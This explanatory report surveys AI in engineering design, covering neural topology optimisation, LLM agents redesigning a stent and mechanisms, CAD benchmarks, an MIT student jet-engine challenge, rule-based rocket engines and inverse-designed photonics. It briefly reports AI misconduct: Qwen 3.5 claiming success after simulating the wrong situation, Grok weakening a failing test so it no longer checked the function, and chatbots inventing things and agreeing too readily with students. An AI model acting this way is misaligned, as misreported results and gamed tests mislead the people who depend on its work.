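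The number of designs in a network's training set is roughly the minimum number of problems it must solve before it saves any time. If the classical program made n training designs at t_c seconds each, producing the data took n × t_c seconds, and even a network that trained and ran instantly would need n uses to make up that time. Woldseth and colleagues mention a network trained on 333,000 optimised designs, which would have to solve at least 333,001 similar problems to save any time. A network can beat this limit if people use it on larger problems than those it was trained on. The two million random problems that the OAT team generated had at most 16,384 elements each, a quarter as many as a 256 × 256 grid.

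### Reuse and interactive design

Heyrani Nobari and colleagues concede that the computing "seems hard to justify" by this measure, but consider the measure too narrow. Many processors can generate the data at the same time, so the work took less than a month. Once the model is public, people without powerful computers can use it too. If 10,000 engineers each made ten designs a day with OAT, they would reach 5.3 million designs in 53 days.

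That argument depends on one model covering those engineers' problems, but OAT handles only stiffness on two-dimensional rectangles. The team hopes to extend it to other physics. OAT's autoencoder can already compress and rebuild heat-sink designs unlike anything in its training data, though rebuilding a finished design is much easier than creating one.

Fast answers also help an engineer who wants to try many loads and supports in one sitting. The network is already trained by then, so the engineer notices only the wait for each answer. For a typical 256 × 256 problem, OAT shortens that wait by about a second at equal quality. Classical programs can also be interactive. Apps for handheld devices have offered coarse topology optimisation since 2013, according to *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision* (Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro, 2026).

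Diffusion models can also suggest several designs for the same problem. When the OAT team generated 64 designs for each random problem and kept the best, the failure rate fell from 39% to 11.5%. However, finding the best one requires a finite-element analysis of every candidate.

Neural networks could save more time on large three-dimensional parts. Pedrini and colleagues wrote a classical program that optimises designs with 4.2 to 5.2 million elements in 9 to 35 minutes on a consumer GPU, and it can include stress limits and allow for manufacturing errors. A network that did this in a second would be very useful, but generating two million training examples at nine minutes each would take one such GPU 34 years. Lou and colleagues leave three-dimensional parts and irregular meshes to future work.

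Networks can also speed up the classical loop without replacing it, an approach Woldseth and colleagues considered more promising. *eCNNTO* (2026) describes several examples, including a network that takes the first few rounds of SIMP as input and cuts the total number by 40%. Others learn during the optimisation, from the analyses it has already run. The method that scored best in the 2022 review worked this way and needed almost no training time, so it could save time from the first design.

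## Can language-model agents redesign parts and invent mechanisms?

Topology optimisation, and the neural networks trained to imitate it, place material to carry known loads. An LLM agent can attempt any design it can describe in a CAD program, including assemblies with moving parts. As in the stent study, the agent writes a design, reads the simulation results and revises it.

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) divided the design work among four agents and found that simulation feedback made a large difference. A planner received the supports, the loads and the permitted space, a CAD engineer turned the plan into Python code, and two reviewers checked the shape and ran a finite-element analysis. The goal was a light part with a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning the metal could withstand two to five times the peak stress before yielding. With finite-element feedback,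 49 of 83 designs (59%) reached this range. When the reviewers could only look at pictures of the part, 6 of 27 (22%) did, and most of the others were stronger than necessary. The agents' most common mistakes were placing material outside the permitted space and leaving pieces unconnected.

### Fifteen simulations for a stent

In the stent study by Starostina and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values. In earlier studies that give a figure, the language model set between 2 and 25. The stent has five zigzag rings, with 60 bends in all, joined by eight short links. When a balloon opens the stent, strain concentrates in the bends. Magnesium alloys tolerate less strain than the metals in permanent stents, so the strain in the bends largely determines whether the stent is damaged.

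The objective was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 bends. The expanded stent had to be as wide inside as the original, and it could not use more metal than the original or shorten more as it opened. The researchers fixed these rules before the run, and nobody intervened during it.

One of the 15 simulations was used on the original design, leaving 14 for new ones. GPT-6 Astra first tried three ideas. Making the struts much longer cut the strain by 15% but left the stent too narrow inside. Widening the tips of the bends and shortening the struts increased the strain. Reshaping the edges of every bend and changing the links cut the strain by 24%. The agent kept the new edge shapes, lengthened the struts by about a fifth over the next rounds, and finished with small corrections to individual bends. Its thirteenth design had 32% less strain than the original and met every limit. The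 model calls cost $19.44, and the run took 35 hours, most of it spent on simulation. Rebuilding and remeshing a design changed its score by at most 2% of the original's strain, so the improvement is much larger than the noise.

The search was easier than one over 1,650 independent values, because the agent gave the same shape to whole families of bends. Most of its designs can be described with 27 to 40 numbers. A conventional optimiser could handle that many, but a person would first have to decide which bends to group and what to vary, whereas GPT-6 Astra made those decisions itself.

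### Did the agent use the simulation results?

A language model may know enough about stents from its training to suggest a good design without relying much on the simulation. Starostina and colleagues tested this by varying the information they gave GPT-6 Astra. In a single call during development, the model proposed uniform struts without the original's narrow tips, which lowered the strain by 7.5%. It proposed a weaker version of the same change when the researchers withheld the results for individual bends, so the idea came from prior knowledge. When they kept all the numbers but removed every physical description, its proposal brought no improvement and made the stent shorten 66% more.

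The researchers also replayed the main run up to a chosen round and then shuffled the results among similar bends. When they did this after the first round, the agent predicted the three most strained bends in each of six new designs. With shuffled results, 14 of its 18 predictions were among the five bends that looked worst in those results, and only one was among the five that were really worst. With the real results, 12 of the 18 were among the five that were really worst. The researchers repeated the test just before the best design, when the agent was correcting individual bends. The agent aimed its changes at the most strained bends in both continuations with real results and in neither continuation with shuffled results.

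The agent therefore reads the results, although two continuations of each kind are a small sample. The test is less informative about the source of the 32% improvement. The corrections to individual bends changed the score by less than the noise, and three quarters of the improvement came from the first round, when the agent had only its general knowledge and the results for the original stent. The errors in its strain predictions also fell, from 6–12% of the original's strain in the first round to about 2% from the fourth round on. Some of that drop may be because the later designs differed less from one another.

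### How did conventional optimisers do?

Tosca, an established industrial shape-optimisation program, moves every surface point of the mesh, about 17,600 on the stent, in small steps. Starting from the original stent and given the same 15 simulations, it lowered the strain by 10% at its third simulation but no further after that. The program was minimising peak stress in the regions it could change. That stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in the regions that had to stay fixed.

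Tosca did better when it started from GPT-6 Astra's design with uniform struts, reaching 20% less strain than the original. It thinned the struts and moved the metal to the bends. The agent could not do this, because its design file gave each strut the same width as the neighbouring bend. At the end of its main run, the agent asked for separate strut widths.

The 32% and 10% figures don't compare the two methods at their best, because Tosca ran with its standard settings and without the limits on inner width and shortening. Two Tosca set-ups closer to the agent's objective failed to beat the original stent, but Starostina and colleagues say an expert might well succeed with a different set-up. They also tried two simpler problems, including an example that comes with Tosca. The table gives the reduction in strain or stress for each.

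| Problem | Adjustable values for the agent | Language models | Tosca | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | 32% | 10% | Not run |
| Plate with a hole (Tosca's example) | Up to 26 | 27–47% | 36% | 27%, with two values |
| Single bend | 4 | 10–22% | Not run | 9–15% |

On the plate, nine of 12 runs by four language models beat Tosca, including all the runs by GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The advantage was less reliable on the single bend. Only one of six language models met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to beat the typical Bayesian run in two of its three sessions. The figures for the bend leave out ten sessions that ended early, mostly because they reached a spending limit. None of those ten improved the design by more than about 6%.

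### A more detailed simulation

The simulation that guided the agent covered only the stent's expansion, but a doctor receives the stent already crimped, or squeezed, onto the balloon. The earlier GPT-6 Astra design that had 14% less strain than the original in a simulation with crimping also had 63% less damage at its most damaged point at full expansion.

Other results were less favourable. Because the design spread the strain more widely, 8.6% of its metal passed the point at which tiny voids begin to merge, compared with 7.0% in the original. It also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring bends touched when it was fully crimped. Nothing in the agent's objective discouraged these problems. The final design, with the 32% improvement, has not had this check, and the study includes no physical tests of either design. By contrast, a magnesium stent designed by conventional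 optimisation has been through laboratory and in vivo tests.

People also wrote the simulation set-up, which some language models get wrong. When the researchers asked language models to write a complete study of a simple stretched bar, GPT-6 Astra and several others succeeded, but Alibaba's older Qwen 3.5 did so in only one of nine sessions. In three of its failures, Qwen reported success after running a simulation of the wrong situation, such as a bar with no pulling force.

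### Can agents design mechanisms that work?

A mechanism gives the agent more freedom than a stent, which keeps the same basic layout when its dimensions change. The agent can choose the mechanism's parts and how they move. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of design with FunCADBench, a set of 46 kinds of mechanism, from scissors and clamps to mechanical counters and coin sorters. The agent receives a description of what the object must do and designs the parts, the connections and the way to operate it.

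Designs for the same task can need different tests. An alarm clock, for example, could run on a weight that someone has to lift or a spring that someone has to wind. Each task therefore has a fixed list of functions to test, and a separate agent works out where to push, what load to apply and what to measure on a particular design. A program then simulates the mechanism and passes it only if it performs every function and its parts do not overlap at any position checked.

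Each model had one attempt per task, lasting up to three hours. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 22, xAI's Grok 4.6 solved 19 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 14. Between them, they solved 34 different tasks. Fable solved 27 of the 31 tasks of low or medium complexity but only five of the 15 most complex, and no other model solved more than one of those 15. None of the four produced a working bicycle, alarm clock, coin sorter or music box. They also failed on a hinged toolbox, one of the simplest tasks, although GPT-6 Astra and Grok solved it in later experiments.

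Every model did worst on contact, which includes friction, locking and parts that engage and release. In one of Grok's door latches, the door opened and closed correctly, but the latch came to rest on the edge of the strike plate instead of entering the opening. Grok reshaped the bevel and added a small shoulder to catch the plate. This fixed the locking but left the latch overlapping the faceplate, which took another revision to correct.

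### What did structured tests add?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the help that two of the models received during design. The table shows how many of the 46 tasks each model solved.

| Help during design | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with the agent choosing the tests | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every function, reporting only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
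| Tests of every function, with measurements and reasons for failure | 22 | 19 |

Access to a simulator was not enough to ensure a working mechanism, because the agents' own tests often didn't cover everything the mechanism had to do. GPT-6 Astra tested the timekeeping part of an alarm clock for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately, but never checked that someone could set, trigger and stop the alarm while the clock kept time. In the finished model, the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever. When a test of a ratchet screwdriver became numerically unstable, Grok replaced the test with a much shorter one that no longer checked whether the screwdriver could drive a screw.

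Full tests can expose faults that appear only in repeated use. Fable's gripper held its test block the first time, but the block tipped over on release, and the jaws closed on empty space on the second attempt. Fable reduced the gripper's operating force and widened both the pads and the support under the block. The new version gripped the block both times.

GPT-6 Astra scored zero with pass-or-fail feedback mostly because it stopped early. It handed in partial results in 43 of 46 runs, typically with more than two of its three hours left. Grok usually kept working until its time ran out. Images mattered much less than measurements. When the design agent could not see images, GPT-6 Astra still solved 20 tasks and Grok 18.

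Most of Grok's improvement came from access to records of earlier attempts rather than from extra attempts. It originally solved 19 tasks. With eight independent attempts per task, it solved 24, and with eight attempts and access to those records, it solved 36.

These results depend on a simulation that treats parts as rigid bodies, so a thin lever cannot bend or snap, and that can replace the contact between gear teeth with an idealised coupling. GPT-6 Astra configured the final tests for all the models' designs, so some results could be wrong even though a program decided them. The researchers printed and assembled several mechanisms, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer, and filmed them working. They present these as examples and report no measurements of force, wear or reliability.

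Most of this work is also hard to call invention. People have long made nail clippers, winches and combination locks, and language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of them. The agents had to turn that knowledge into working geometry, which is difficult, but the benchmark does not test whether a mechanism is new.

### Meeting a full engineering specification

A customer usually wants more than a mechanism that moves correctly. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hephaestus-CCX, a benchmark of 50 engineering briefs with numerical requirements. One brief is for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, which must be built from steel tubing of a given size. The frame has to survive impacts and a rollover without yielding or buckling, and the area around the driver's helmet may move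 by no more than 25 mm.

None of the 400 first attempts by models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement. After one round of feedback from finite-element analysis, one of 400 revised designs did. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.5 also had a planning template, rendered views of its designs and up to ten attempts. It met every requirement in nine of the 50 briefs, and an average of 60.5% of the requirements per brief.

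In one of the nine successes, the agent replaced a slender, poorly braced steel column with a braced box that could carry the load. In three others, the structure was already mostly adequate, and the agent only had to add labels or mass data that the checking program needed. The strict pass rate therefore understates the models' ability to design a sound structure, though it also shows that they often failed to deliver a complete, usable file.

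EngDesign, an older benchmark, covers a wider range of engineering, but only 20 of its 101 tasks are mechanical or structural. In 2025, Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Engineering AGI*, found that the best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the tasks. On a subset of 71, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback. No model solved any of the analogue circuit tasks, even after ten rounds. Much stronger models have come out since both benchmarks were run, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The improvement from feedback is more likely to hold for current models, since newer models also improved with feedback on FunCADBench.

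### No expert given the same task

None of these studies gave an expert the same problem and resources as the agent. EngDesign comes closest, because each task includes a design that meets all its requirements. Graduate students and researchers supplied these designs, so people can meet requirements that the models often could not. But the same people wrote the requirements, and nobody measured how other engineers would do under the same conditions.

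Comparisons with software can also leave out the weight and strength of the parts, which are the most important measures. Berger and colleagues compared their agents with topology optimisation on speed and ease of editing, but not on weight or strength. They report 18.6 seconds for topology optimisation and 28.7 for the agents. However, 28.7 seconds is also their average for one round of the agents' loop, and a finished design took 2.5 to 6 rounds on average, depending on the model. The agents were therefore probably several times slower, though they produced a CAD model that an engineer could edit directly.

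The baseline for the stent was an openly published research design, not a leading commercial product. The tips of the bends in that design were almost a fifth narrower than the struts, which concentrated the bending there. As with the GE bracket, a large improvement may partly reflect a weak starting point. A specialist might have noticed the narrow tips at once and found a similar improvement, or might have missed what the agent found in its first round. Researchers could test this by giving experienced stent designers the same 15 simulations and limits, then building the best designs from the designers and the agent.

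## What happened when AI-designed devices and engines were built?

In early 2026, 31 MIT undergraduates set out to build small jet engines with AI as their main engineering partner. They had to make or buy every part, put the engine together and start it, whereas the agents that redesigned stents and mechanisms got their feedback from simulations. Engineers at OpenAI and at LEAP 71, a Dubai company that develops rocket engines, have also built working hardware from computer-generated designs.

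### Student jet engines

A jet engine compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The remaining energy pushes the gas out of the back and produces thrust. If the compressor and turbine waste too much energy, the engine cannot keep itself turning. The blades have to spin very close to the case around them, because gas that leaks past their tips does no useful work. A small error in alignment, or in the allowance for the metal expanding as it heats up, can make the blades touch the case.

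MIT called the competition the JARVIS Challenge (Jet-engine AI Research and Validation Intensive Sprint). According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, each engine was supposed to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (about 220 to 445 newtons) and complete five 60-second runs on Jet-A, a standard airliner fuel. Many of the students had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. They had machine shops, outside manufacturers, professional design software and almost unlimited use of leading language models. The organisers could read the students' prompts and see what each one cost.

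The seven teams used AI to summarise textbooks, learn the design software, build spreadsheets, find suppliers and compare possible layouts. One team used an agent as its project manager. AI became less helpful in the second week, when the teams began detailed CAD work and prototypes of the combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns. Claude and ChatGPT were still good at suggesting alternatives, but they made things up, agreed too readily with the students and were poor at physics. John Zhang, a teaching assistant, noticed that students who got no useful answers early became frustrated and stopped using AI, so some teams may have missed useful help later.

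The students also got hints from people. In weekly reviews, Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, pointed teams towards problems without solving them. For instance, he might ask whether they knew what a rabbet fit was (a stepped joint that keeps two parts centred on the same axis).

One team withdrew in the first week, and three became finalists. Fast and Fractured, a finalist with no previous gas turbine experience, relied heavily on AI to compare designs. Its small test combustor was the only one to light at the first attempt. Supplier problems then delayed its full engine for weeks. When the engine ran, the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. MIT AeroAstro does not say whether the design, the machining or the assembly was to blame, so the failure is not clear evidence against the AI's advice.

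The winners, 811 Crew, knew more about turbomachinery at the start and were reluctant to use AI throughout. Their engine started, switched to Jet-A fuel and produced net thrust, though MIT AeroAstro does not report how much or whether the engine completed the five runs. Team member Elizabeth Tupaj concluded that AI "can't do design," at least with its abilities at the time.

The whole project took longer than the four weeks in the headline description, and Fast and Fractured's engine probably took months. According to a caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), the four weeks covered designing the engine and building and testing a small-scale combustor. The News International's *Can AI design jet engine?* (2026) places the competition in MIT's Independent Activities Period, in January, and the two teams had completed their full engine tests by the end of May.

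Spakovszky concluded that AI can substantially speed up the engineering of safety-critical hardware, but that teams' results still depended on engineering judgement and manufacturing was the slowest step. The competition supports his conclusions about judgement and manufacturing better than the one about speed, because every team had access to AI and there was no comparison with similar students working without it. Suppliers delayed one finalist's engine for weeks, and students found that the suppliers who delivered were the ones they knew personally, while those found through AI had no interest in their tight schedule.

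The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of experience. Zachary Cordero, another of the professors in charge, reported that performance correlated strongly with year in school, and the younger students used AI more. Andreea Bobu, also a professor on the project, observed that the fastest team during the sprint was experienced and used AI heavily, and that the winners' scepticism had slowed them down. This is consistent with AI helping most when users can catch its mistakes, but seven teams are too few to establish that.

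### A device designed in under a week

Language models improved greatly during 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can operate design programs directly, whereas the students mostly asked language models for advice. OpenAI says the model can lay out a printed circuit board in KiCad, an open-source electronics program. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) cautioned that how well the model would do such advanced work in the real world was not yet known.

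In November, OpenAI presented a device for talking to Codex, its coding agent, that two members of its hardware team had designed using GPT-6 Astra. They wanted to find out whether the model could produce a complete device without anyone directly editing the design. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), the model worked out what the device needed to do and developed its appearance, drawing on games, toys and a recent OpenAI collaboration with the keyboard maker Work Louder. It then designed the case and internal structure, chose the electronic components, and laid out a circuit board to fit inside. It also designed the user interface and produced the firmware, the software that runs on the device.

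The two staff members finished the design as a side project in less than a week. A contract manufacturer then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. But the device needed several rounds of review and revision to reach production standard, because GPT-6 Astra had not consistently allowed for tolerances, assembly details or the manufacturer's capabilities.

A tolerance is the amount by which a real dimension may differ from the one in the drawing. If five parts sit in a row inside a case and each has a tolerance of 0.1 mm, the row can be up to 0.5 mm too long. If the designer has left a gap of 0.3 mm, everything fits in the CAD model, but some of the real cases will not close. Leaving more room everywhere can make parts rattle or a button miss its switch. A few prototypes may not reveal the fault, because most units will be close to the intended size and a technician can adjust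 the others by hand, which a factory making thousands cannot do.

The project is good evidence that a language model can take a simple product from an idea to a physical prototype, across several kinds of engineering. It is weaker evidence about speed, since nobody designed the same device conventionally for comparison, and the week does not include manufacturing or all the later revisions. OpenAI also chose the task for its own model.

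OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* says that its models are helping its own teams test ideas and iterate faster. Its engineers use them to create and modify CAD models, prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. The hardware team's use of the models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), has grown 23-fold since February, according to 凤凰网. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the resulting designs.

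### CAD and circuit board benchmarks

Along with the device, OpenAI published scores on BenchCAD 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reconstruct three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting, and a newer internal model, about which OpenAI gave no details, scored 0.875.

AI models have also improved rapidly at computer-aided design (CAD). In September, *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the best models had nearly reached the top score on the benchmark's original version. Two months later, *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) covered version 2.1, whose core test has 100 cases across six tasks. The tasks include rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings or rendered views,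 and wiring circuit boards.

| Model | BenchCAD version | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0 | Highest reasoning setting | 0.594 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 2.0 | Not disclosed | 0.875 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | With tools | 0.444 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | With tools | 0.835 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | Standard | 0.754 |

The versions and set-ups differ, so the table doesn't reliably show which company's model is better. The two Claude models can be compared more fairly because both used the same version with tools. The score nearly doubled between them.

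When a model rebuilds a part from a drawing, someone else has already made the design decisions. The model can copy the drawing perfectly even if nobody could assemble the parts in it. High scores on this task therefore do not show that the newer models would have avoided the mistakes in OpenAI's device. They also do not show that a mechanism will work, which FunCADBench tests in simulation.

A circuit board can also pass its design checks and fail once it is built. Programs such as KiCad can check that every required connection exists and that the copper tracks are far enough apart. But chips, for example, often need a small capacitor close by to steady their power supply. If the designer puts it at the far end of the board, every connection is still correct, but the chip may reset whenever it suddenly draws more current. Engineers usually find such faults by powering up the board and measuring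 it.

In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, technology investor Keil (2026) cites three benchmarks from outside the large AI companies as showing steady improvement in hardware design: EEBench, CAD Arena and his own LuxoBench. He writes that leading models can now design custom circuit boards, find off-the-shelf components and describe how to put them together, but he considers the models "far from superhuman". Steady improvement on EEBench does not by itself show how often a board works the first time someone builds it, or how the models compare with experienced electrical engineers.

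### Rocket engines from written rules

LEAP 71's rocket engines, which headlines describe as AI-designed, have been through more demanding physical tests than OpenAI's device. The company calls the software behind them, Noyron, a "Large Computational Engineering Model", but it works quite differently from a large language model despite the similar name. Noyron turns a set of performance requirements into a shape that a 3D printer can make, using physics and design rules that engineers have written into it rather than learning to design engines from examples.

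A standard textbook formula shows how one such rule can work. The thrust F of a rocket engine is

F = C_F p_c A_t,

where p_c is the pressure in the combustion chamber and A_t is the area of the throat, the narrowest part of the nozzle. C_F is a number, often around 1.5, that depends on the nozzle's shape and the outside air pressure. If a customer wants 20 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust and the chamber pressure is 50 bar, or 5 million pascals, the throat area must be 20,000 / (1.5 × 5,000,000) ≈ 0.0027 m². That gives a diameter of about 58 mm. Further rules can then set the flow of propellant, the heat reaching the wall, the size of the cooling channels and the thinnest wall the printer can produce. If the customer asks for a different thrust, the program can recalculate all of these without anyone redrawing the engine.

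This approach resembles the expert systems of earlier AI research, which also applied rules that people had written down. Engineers can trace a bad dimension to a particular rule and correct it for all later engines, but the quality of the design depends on what the engineers knew. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that Noyron generated the engines "without direct human design input". That may be true of each engine, but people supplied the design knowledge in advance.

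The first Noyron engine to be tested burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and had a thrust of 5 kN. LEAP 71 had it printed in copper and test-fired at Airborne Engineering's site in Britain. It worked on the first attempt and completed all its tests, including a long burn, according to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*. The company later fired kerosene engines of 1.5 to 7.5 kN in various materials and configurations.

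LEAP 71 then moved on to methane and to larger engines, firing two with a thrust of 20 kN each. One had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike and can adjust to the surrounding air pressure as the rocket climbs. The spike is difficult to cool because it sits in the hot gas. LEAP 71 went from specifications to ignition in less than three weeks, whereas a traditional programme can take many months or even years.

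The bell-nozzle engine reached its target pressure and thrust and ran steadily. LEAP 71 reported a combustion efficiency above 93%. By the usual definition, an engine at 93% needs about 7.5% more propellant (1/0.93 ≈ 1.075) than one with perfect combustion to maintain the same chamber pressure.

The methane tests were only partly successful by LEAP 71's own standard. The company told Davies, of *TCT Magazine*, that Noyron now produces kerosene engines that are right first time, and that it was "close to achieving the same" for methane. Success with kerosene therefore did not fully carry over to methane, even though much of the physics is the same. The larger engines also had operational difficulties.

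The three weeks are impressive partly because they include manufacturing, the step that held up the MIT students. Printing helps because it can produce a chamber with its cooling channels already inside, which leaves fewer parts to order and join. The job is also easier in that a rocket's combustion chamber and nozzle have no moving parts, whereas the students' engines needed a rotor that could spin at high speed without touching its case. A hot-fire test shows that an engine works, but not that it is lighter, more efficient or longer-lasting than one an experienced team would have designed.

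LEAP 71 planned to fire a 200 kN engine in 2026 and was preparing to manufacture designs ten times more powerful. At the same chamber pressure, a 200 kN engine needs ten times the throat area of a 20 kN engine. In March, Aspire Space (2026) announced that a Shanghai company had finished printing a metre-tall 200 kN aerospike. Aspire Space wants to use the engine in the upper stage of a reusable launch system, and scheduled the first firing for later in the year.

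## Why do computer-designed antennas and optical chips look so strange, and do they work better?

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that look like bent paper clips. An evolutionary program had designed them, and NASA Tech Briefs describes them as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Similar searches have since produced optical chips full of irregular holes and radio chips that resemble QR codes. These devices all steer electromagnetic waves and have no moving parts, so they avoid the rubbing and jamming that stopped some of the mechanisms and student jet engines.

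### The antenna on NASA's ST5 mission

The Space Technology 5 (ST5) satellites were about half a metre across. According to *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003), the antenna had to fit in a space about 15 cm wide and high, receive at 7.2 GHz and transmit at 8.47 GHz. At every angle between 40° and 80° from its axis, its gain had to be at least 0 decibels (dB), which means a signal at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.

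The program stored each antenna as a set of drawing commands. One command added a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and three others changed the direction of the next piece. The commands formed a tree, so the wire could fork. The program drew one arm and copied it three times at 90° intervals, because the engineers had already decided on four identical arms. A second program allowed no forks and stored the coordinates of each bend, which took 12 numbers for an arm of four segments.

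The first program's fitness function, which it tried to minimise, multiplied three terms:

F = V × [1 + 0.1 Σ max(0, 0.5 − g)] × (1 + 0.1n).

V grows as more signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. The sum runs over directions 5° apart, and g is the gain in each. The last term adds a further penalty for each of the n directions where the gain is zero or less. The team set the target at 0.5 dB instead of the required 0 to leave room for simulation errors. The program also simulated each antenna several times with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness, and counted only the worst score. This discouraged designs that would work only if built perfectly.

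NASA's team built the best antenna from each program. Both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna, a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral), according to Hornby, Lohn and Linden. The evolved antennas were designed to meet the mission's written requirements, but the contractor designed for a "desired" pattern that the mission's managers had also issued, with more gain at 80° and 90°. The helix did not strictly meet the written requirements, but the managers accepted it.

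The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, and it took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. But it was slightly difficult to make without automated wire-bending and soldering machines.

Then the mission's orbit changed, which changed the antenna requirements. The team mostly rewrote the fitness functions, and within a month it had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. One of these designs flew, so the published comparison with the helix is about its predecessors. The redesign was impressively quick, though nobody recorded how long the contractor would have needed.

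### How inverse design works

Photonic chips guide light along thin strips of silicon called waveguides. A common component, the wavelength splitter, sends different colours of light to different outputs so that one fibre can carry several streams of data. Conventional splitters are tens to hundreds of micrometres (µm) across. Designers usually pick a known structure and tune two to six of its dimensions.

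In *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer* (2015), Piggott, Lu and colleagues started with an empty square 2.8 µm wide, with one waveguide leading in and two leading out. They specified that more than 90% of the light at 1,300 nm should leave through one output and less than 1% through the other, and the reverse at 1,550 nm.

Each point in the square has a permittivity ε, which describes how strongly the material there affects the light. As with the densities in topology optimisation, ε can at first take any value between those of air and silicon. Each round then has three steps:

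1. A forward simulation sends light in through the input and computes the electric field E_f at every point.
2. A backward (adjoint) simulation sends the wanted light in through the output, with a suitable strength and phase, and computes a second field, E_a.
3. The program multiplies the two fields at each point r to find how a small change in material there would affect the transmission T:

∂T/∂ε(r) ∝ Re[E_f(r) · E_a(r)].

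Changing the material at a point can help only if light from the input reaches that point and light scattered there can reach the output. E_f measures the first condition. E_a measures the second, because light follows the same routes in both directions. As usual with the adjoint method, the number of points hardly affects the amount of computation, although this team's solver needed a separate pair of simulations for each wavelength. The program adjusts the whole pattern and repeats, typically several hundred times. Blind search would be hopeless because a cube 2 µm wide, divided into 20 nm pixels, has 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, as Schul, Mason and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems*.

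The Stanford program later replaced the intermediate values with sharp boundaries between silicon and air. Finally, it optimised for ten wavelengths instead of two, because designs that work over a broad band also tend to tolerate fabrication errors. The whole design took about 36 hours on one server.

The resulting splitter was the smallest of its kind. The built devices lost 2 to 4 decibels (dB), so only 40–63% of the light reached the right output, short of the 90% in the specification. The team attributed the difference between simulated and measured performance to imperfect fabrication.

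### From the laboratory to the foundry

Schul and colleagues, from the same Stanford group, list four silicon splitters to show the field's progress. They report lower loss figures for the 2015 device than the original report did.

| Year | Channels | Spacing between channels | Measured loss | Size | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 250 nm | 1.8–2.4 dB | 2.8 × 2.8 µm | University |
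| 2018 | 3 | 40 nm | 2.3–2.8 dB | 5.5 × 4.5 µm | University |
| 2024 | 4 | 20 nm | 2–3.3 dB | 14 × 16 µm | Commercial foundry |
| 2025 | 2 | 15 nm | 1.9–3.9 dB | 12 × 12 µm | University |

The splitters' loss has hardly changed in ten years. The progress has been in manufacturing and in separating wavelengths that are closer together, which is harder. Google designed the 2024 splitter, which performed consistently across 34 chips.

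University laboratories usually draw these patterns with an electron beam, which is precise but cannot make devices at scale. Commercial foundries print them with light, which blurs the smallest features. In *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries*, Piggott, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported the first successful inverse-designed devices from a commercial silicon photonics process. Their design program ruled out very narrow gaps and tight curves, but the devices still needed exemptions from some of the foundry's normal rules. A three-way power splitter lost only 0.4 dB. A device meant to split light equally between two outputs worked best at about 1,505 nm instead of 1,545 nm, probably because of fabrication errors.

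The group had already made the three-channel splitter with an electron beam before the foundry produced its version. For the earlier device, Su, Piggott and colleagues (2017) report a peak loss of 1.55 dB in simulation and 2.29 dB once built, in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact on-chip narrowband three-channel wavelength demultiplexer*. The foundry's version lost between 1.2 and 3.1 dB, depending on the channel.

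*Toward Topology-Optimized Foundry PDKs* (Hiesener, Kaushalram and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2026) presents one of the fairest comparisons with conventional design. The group began with a textbook splitter, which divides light between two outputs, and used software to tune two of its dimensions. They then blurred its edges slightly and refined the shape with 60 rounds of topology optimisation, applying the foundry's rules throughout. GlobalFoundries, a large chip manufacturer, made both versions. The measured loss fell from 0.20 dB (4.5% of the light) to 0.14 dB (3.2%). This improvement of 0.06 dB was almost as large as the 0.07 dB in simulation.

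The group also improved two splitters from GlobalFoundries' library of standard components. One sent 52% of the light to one side before refinement and 49.9% after. Even so, Hiesener and colleagues knew of no topology-optimised device in any commercial foundry's standard library.

### "500 times smaller"

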